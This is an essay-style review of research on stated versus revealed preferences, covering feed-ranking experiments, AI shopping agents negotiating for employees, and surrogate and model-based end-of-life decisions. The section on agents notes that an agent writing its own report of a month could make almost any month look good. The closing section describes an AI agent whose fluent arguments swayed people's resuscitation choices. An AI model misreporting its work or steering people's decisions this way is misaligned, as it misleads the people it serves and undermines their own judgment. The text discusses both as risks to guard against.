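Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied a real feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

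Users liked the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they liked the ranking's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Across all tweets, the ranking's choices made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

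The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed scores well on what users wanted by design, so we can't use it to test whether stated preferences satisfy people. But it also had less anger and less hostility between political sides than Twitter's ranking. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from people on the other side.

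A feed can match what someone says they want and still give them a one-sided picture. The method might be at fault, since twenty tweets left little choice and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. Some people may also want a one-sided picture after thinking about it. If we judge feeds by retrospective endorsement, we can't count this against a feed whose user is content, even if the user's neighbors have reason to object.

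Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile toward the other side, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile and no longer favored the reader's own side. An agent can likewise consider other people wherever its principal has no strong preference.

### Feeds ranked by values that users set

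Asking about every post would exhaust anybody. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about their values instead. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each of the nineteen Schwartz values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the software ranks posts by:

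score of a post = sum of (weight of each value × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose Ana gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a colleague's fundraiser, rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth, scores 3. A post about someone's new car, rated 0 for caring and 6 for wealth, scores −3.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw their own X feed in two versions, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feed 73 percent of the time if they had changed one slider, but about 62 percent of the time if they had changed more than one.

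The order of posts in the feeds people made was almost unrelated to X's order. The rank correlation was 0.06, which means that a pair of posts appeared in the same order in both feeds only about 53 percent of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That fits the mismatch Epstein and colleagues found between users' values and the posts X promoted, though a correlation near zero shows only that the two orders are unrelated, not that they conflict.

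Among 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.39 on average. Some of the gap is reasonable, since Ana might care about financial security and still not want to read about other people's money. But participants filled in the questionnaire just before using the sliders, so the agreement may partly come from people trying to be consistent.

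In the experiments, each person took part in one session, which tested whether they could recognize a feed that followed their settings. People could, but this doesn't show that they liked the feed or would still be using it a month later.

### Young adults and the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked people how satisfied they were. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

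The researchers interviewed 20 of these people, all of whom had engaged with low-quality news but then gave it at most one of their ten coins. Each participant described the values that should guide the feed of an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, built that feed from 15 posts, and then compared it with the same posts ranked by their Facebook engagement. Most were more satisfied with their own version, which they described as more balanced and factual.

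Four of the 20 people produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable. An agent could serve these two better by following their stated aim and checking the sources itself than by following their selections, which didn't reflect that aim.

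Unlike the third feed in the Twitter audit, these feeds kept a mix of political views. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences doesn't have to create echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for someone else, whereas the Twitter users were saying what they wanted to see themselves. It is easy to recommend opposing views to a stranger, and the researchers had also balanced the posts in advance.

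### Whether people are only repeating their ideals

Just as past choices have an advantage in predicting choices, stated ideals have an advantage in predicting stated judgments. Someone who believes that serious reading is good for them may say an article made them better off because it was serious. That answer would repeat their ideal and be weak evidence of what the article did for them.

This is a serious problem for the news study. Participants stated their values, built a feed to match and judged it within about an hour, knowing which feed was theirs. Khambatta and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of the problem because they never asked people in the main experiment about their ideals, so those people had no earlier answer to live up to. But participants would still have known that personal finance is more respectable than a paternity scandal, and their answers may reflect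 that.

The sizes of the effects give some reason to suspect that people were only repeating what sounds respectable. The ideal articles had their largest advantages on questions about being better off and about whether the company had people's best interests at heart. Their advantage was much smaller on using the service again, and the one real choice in the experiment went against them. But if people were only saying what sounds respectable, we might expect them to claim that they enjoyed the ideal articles more, and they said they didn't.

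Willingness to pay should help, because a person who spends money on a recommendation service can't spend it on something else. In this experiment, however, participants only typed in an amount and didn't have to pay it, so the 35-cent difference is one more stated opinion. Almost half of the participants in a pilot study typed zero. The difference would be stronger evidence if the researchers had charged people for another month.

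Later conduct is harder to fake, but it can mislead too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can keep watching a feed because it is hard to leave. Suppose that 70 percent of the people a calm feed serves well are still using it after three months, compared with 30 percent of the people it serves badly. For a feed that is hard to leave, suppose the figures are 90 and 80 percent. If we start with a 50 percent estimate that a feed serves someone well, their continued use should change it as follows (all figures are invented):

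calm feed: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70 percent

feed that is hard to leave: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent

Staying with a service is good evidence that people value it only when leaving is easy. Their stated wish to continue is most informative when they express it away from the screen, about a future period, and are then bound by their answer.

Asking people repeatedly would also help, since an ideal someone stated on Monday should influence their answers less two months later. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers surveyed people weekly for two months about their experience of one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers decided what that feed should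 favor, so the experiment doesn't compare users' own ideals with their behavior. The same design could if some people's feeds followed their stated ideals and others' followed their clicks.

The evidence so far that people are better served by their ideals is encouraging but rather thin. It comes mainly from one experiment in which people each read one article and gave their judgment minutes later.

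### Agents that spend money or send messages

An agent's mistakes can do much more harm than an unwanted article, which wastes a couple of minutes and which the reader can scroll past. The person the agent acts for may also never notice those mistakes.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then negotiated without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

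The researchers also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be chance.

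People can be content with an agent that has served them badly if they don't know what a better one would have achieved. The shoppers in the chatbot study changed their minds because somebody told them the product didn't meet their requirement. In Anthropic's market, one broken bike sold for $27 more with a different agent, but few people will ever find out that another agent would have got them a better price.

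One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste perfectly, but he probably wouldn't have bought it himself. A feed that recommends a film someone has already seen makes the same mistake, but does almost no harm.

When the software in the feed experiments recommended an article based on people's ideal preferences, 60 percent of them preferred a random one. They felt the benefit of the recommended article only because the experiment required them to read it. Nobody will require Ana to attend the evening classes she says she would ideally like to take. If her agent pays for a year of them and she goes twice, it will have wasted her money. It would do better to book a single class and see whether she goes back.

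Messages raise a different problem because they affect people other than the principal. Ana may be glad that her agent sent her manager a blunt refusal, while her colleagues have to cover the shift. She also can't unsend a message she regrets. The experiments with feeds offer no evidence on how often people regret what an agent says in their name, so a message's fit with Ana's ideals gives an agent little reason to send it before she has seen it.

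Her agent can still use retrospective endorsement if it asks at the right time and gives her the facts. After declining four shifts, it should wait for her next payslip. It could then show her what the shifts would have paid and what she did on those weekends, and ask whether she wants it to keep declining shifts. The figures should come from her payslips and calendar, because an agent that writes its own account of the month can make almost any month look good.

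## Deciding for a patient who cannot be asked

Ana's agent can wait a month and then ask her whether it did right, but doctors can't ask a patient in a coma. Somebody still has to decide whether to operate, resuscitate or stop treatment, so doctors and lawyers have spent decades working out what counts as good evidence of a person's values when that person can no longer explain them.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

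Two standards guide these decisions. Under substituted judgment, the person who decides for the patient, called a surrogate, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would decide if they were in this situation and able to decide, and the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever would be best for the patient overall.

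Suppose a retired dancer is unconscious, and surgeons can save her life only by amputating her leg. She often said she would rather die than lose it. A surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse the operation, while one considering her best interests might accept it, because people often adapt to injuries better than they expect. Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end-of-life medical decisions?* (2025) reports that some people with severe spinal cord injuries rate their quality of life higher a year later than before the injury. In practice the two standards overlap, since what the dancer cares about also affects what is good for her.

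### How the law ranks the evidence

In England and Wales, an advance decision comes first. This is an adult's refusal of a particular treatment, made while they have capacity, which is the ability to make the decision in question. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), the judge confirmed that such a refusal still binds doctors after the patient loses capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) sets out that the refusal must be valid and applicable to the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must say that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

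If there is no binding refusal, doctors act in the patient's best interests. Section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to consider, as far as they reasonably can:

- the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, and in particular any relevant written statement the patient made while they had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the patient's decision
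- any other factors the patient would be likely to consider

The Act singles out written statements but doesn't specify how much more they should count than other evidence. It doesn't list conduct separately, so the way a patient lived matters mainly as evidence of their beliefs and values. Present wishes also count, even if the patient is too confused to make the decision.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence of a patient's wishes must be. A car accident had left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her through a tube. She had once told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court refused the parents' request because it found no "clear and convincing" evidence that she would have wanted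 the feeding to stop. That standard is stricter than the one in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution allows a state to require clear and convincing evidence, and to defer only to the patient's own wishes rather than let her family decide.

The Court reasoned that a state may choose which kind of error to risk. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, new evidence may still correct the mistake, but nobody can correct a wrongful death. In terms of expected harm, stopping is the better choice when the probability that the patient would want it is high enough:

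probability > harm of wrongly stopping / (harm of wrongly stopping + harm of wrongly continuing)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly stopping treatment is four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold rises to 80 percent. The Court didn't set a number. Justice Brennan, who dissented, thought that years of unwanted treatment were also an irreversible harm, which would lower the threshold.

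More of Cruzan's friends later came forward to describe conversations with her. A Missouri judge then allowed her doctors to remove the tube, and she died in December 1990. The new evidence showed that she had said much the same thing to several people, but it included nothing about how she had lived.

### Mrs W's refusal of blood

An English court had to weigh a patient's written words against her later conduct. Mrs W was 80, had Alzheimer's disease and had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life, according to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* (2021). A tumor in her stomach was bleeding. With a transfusion and surgery, she might live another five to ten years. But in 2001 she had signed an advance decision refusing blood even if her life was in danger.

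According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the judge heard *University Hospitals Birmingham v PW* by telephone overnight. PW's advance decision to refuse treatment met the formal requirements and covered the proposed transfusion. But an advance decision is invalid if the patient has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. The hospital, supported by PW's family, had to prove it more likely than not that she had done so.

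The judge noted in particular that Mrs W had given her children power of attorney over her health without telling them about the refusal, and that she had asked doctors to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice without mentioning the refusal to them. The judge ruled the advance decision invalid, which allowed doctors to give her blood in her best interests.

This evidence seems thin for a test that requires a clear inconsistency. A person can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood. Her silence might mean she had changed her mind, but she might also have forgotten the document or expected her children to object. Her silence supports the hospital's case only if a woman who still refused blood would probably have mentioned it.

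The patient's conduct in *HE* was much clearer. She had also signed a refusal as a Jehovah's Witness, but had since given up the belief on which it depended. She had become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam, her childhood faith.

Conduct is harder to interpret when other people have influenced it. A 2004 judgment published by the National Archives describes Ms T, who refused transfusions in writing but had accepted them in several past emergencies, sometimes after clinicians persuaded her. Like Ana's replies to her manager, Ms T's past acceptances could show what she wanted or only what she gave in to. The court found that she lacked capacity, partly because of what she had written in the refusal, according to Mental Health Law Online's *NHS Trust v T [2004] EWHC 1279 (Fam)*. It therefore didn't have to decide which interpretation was right.

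### How well families predict

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who still have capacity what they would want in imaginary situations. They then separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis by Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) that combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Over 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

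*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

Even 68 percent may flatter them, because some choices are easy to guess. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 percent were right. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so surrogates would have done better by always answering yes. Kappa was low, because chance alone would produce 95.1 percent agreement:

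kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

In the hardest of the study's four scenarios, kappa was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

Some studies are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that surrogates' accuracy in predicting what patients would want ranged from 33 to 100 percent across studies, with a median of 71 percent. In one study, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. This may work better than a family conversation in which people are trying not to upset each other.

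Some of the errors probably have causes other than ignorance of the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates want to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own, and that partners may also differ in how much risk they will accept. Other surrogates deliberately choose what they think is best for the patient. A study that counts every mismatch as an error doesn't separate these causes from ignorance of the patient's wishes.

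### Why advance directives often fail to settle the decision

People can record what treatment they would want in an advance directive, but most never write one, and those who do can't foresee every situation. The instruction "no machines" is clear enough for a permanent coma, but not for three days on a ventilator with pneumonia.

People may also misunderstand the treatment. In a Swiss survey of older adults, 65.2 percent wanted doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, but only 9.3 percent correctly estimated how often a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside a hospital. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want resuscitation. A directive can therefore accurately record a choice that the person would not have made with the right facts.

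Preferences can change after the document is signed, too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that most patients' wishes are stable, but about 30 percent of patients change theirs unpredictably. Even current wishes may not reach the doctor. In one study cited by *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the orders in medical records matched patients' expressed wishes only 30.2 percent of the time. Relatives may also dispute that a document is genuine. In a case published by the National Archives, a man's family believed that his living will was a fraud or that he had signed it under pressure, while his fiancée and the witnesses to his signature said it was authentic.

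### A model trained on the patient's own records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a woman of 26 who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would estimate her wishes from surveys of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that other people's answers don't reflect a patient's own values or reasons.

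Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized version, the P4. Developers would further train an existing language model on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, posts, medical records, conversations with doctors, questionnaires, and perhaps purchases and browsing history. Patients could also play games that make them trade one outcome against another, and relatives could supply their own views. Developers could train the model on medical records more times than on purchases to give the records more influence.

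The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made (such as how much to involve their family), and how strong and certain these preferences are. It would combine self-presentation and traces, and training would determine much of the weight given to each.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues add that the P4 should recommend the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would actually have chosen differently, for example by refusing injections only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is close to trusting a person's considered account of their values. But a medical record may show only that the patient refused, so the model would need other evidence, or an assumption, to attribute the refusal to fear rather than principle.

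### Private data

One objection is that nobody should search a patient's private messages to decide their treatment. Earp and colleagues answer that people can consent in advance, and that a hospital could run the model on its own computers without sending the data to a company.

People who never got around to writing a directive may never get around to consenting either. Earp and colleagues suggest that relatives might then consent on the patient's behalf, or that the model might use only public information. Keeping the data in the hospital doesn't protect it from the family. If a son asks why the model thinks his mother would refuse dialysis, the answer might come from a letter she never wanted him to read.

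The public information is also the most polished. Earp and colleagues accept that people curate their posts, but point out that patients may also be selective in what they tell a doctor, for instance by stressing family or religion over personal freedom. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that posts are good enough evidence, since both sources could have the same problem.

### Checking a prediction nobody can confirm

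S can never say whether the model got her wishes right. Earp and colleagues reply that she can't confirm her husband's or parents' predictions either, and that researchers can compare the model's predictions with theirs on hypothetical scenarios. They also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the first machine-learning test of this kind, used data from 1,811 Swiss people. It compared three models, one based on demographic facts, one on data likely to be in a medical record, and one on richer personal information. All three predicted whether people would want resuscitation more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. But if about 65 percent of older Swiss adults want resuscitation, always predicting yes would be right about 65 percent of the time, so the models may have beaten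 partners mainly because partners predict poorly.

Results for language models are also modest. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* had GPT-4 predict choices between two cancer treatments by 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. GPT-4 was right 53 percent of the time when given five sample choices from each patient and 64 percent when given ten, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models may do better. Earp and colleagues are encouraged by the interview-based agents of Park and colleagues, but those agents did poorly when real money was at stake.

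A project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle is preparing to test models on data from real patients. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, the project can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, and doctors follow the prediction, the patient will probably die and can't report the mistake. Survivors may also have adapted to their condition, so being glad to be alive doesn't prove that they would have agreed to treatment beforehand.

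### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Some critics object that even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy, because the patient never made that choice. Earp and colleagues reply that we accept a relative's report of what a patient wanted even if the relative doesn't understand the reasons. But the relative is reporting what the patient said. Any special authority people have over their own values covers what they decided, and a model can predict a decision the patient never considered.

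Existing law seems to fit this distinction. Under section 4(6), a P4's output could at most be evidence of the patient's beliefs and values, because it isn't a written statement by the patient. In a state that, like Missouri, requires clear and convincing evidence, a prediction from a model that is right 70 percent of the time probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a related dilemma. If a patient's records contain good evidence of their wishes, the family and doctors can read it for themselves. If they don't, the model has little to base a personal prediction on. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father. Relatives might never find that email among thousands of others, but a search tool could, and the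 family could then weigh John's own words without relying on the model's conclusion.

Families may also insist on keeping control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one, because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

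A more promising use is to have the model draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion from other researchers. If the person understood and approved the document, it would have an authority that a prediction lacks.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore. Participants told an AI agent what mattered to them, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They made each choice before seeing the agent's recommendation, and could argue with the agent and adjust their preferences between scenarios. They agreed with the agent in 86.7 percent of decisions. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes plans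 to extend the prototype.

Kenny Choo, who led the research, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the 86.7 percent figure as a measure of success. In about 12 percent of cases, the agent disagreed with a participant's first choice and the participant then changed their mind to agree with it. If the 86.7 percent includes these cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time. These participants may have discovered what they really wanted or deferred to a fluent argument. One woman said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, and Choo worries that people could adopt the agent's position along with its words.

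A directive written this way should therefore record the person's first answer, what the agent said next, and the person's final answer. The person could then review the directive a few weeks later without the agent. For the six participants who couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, even an imperfect record might be better than leaving the decision to a stranger.
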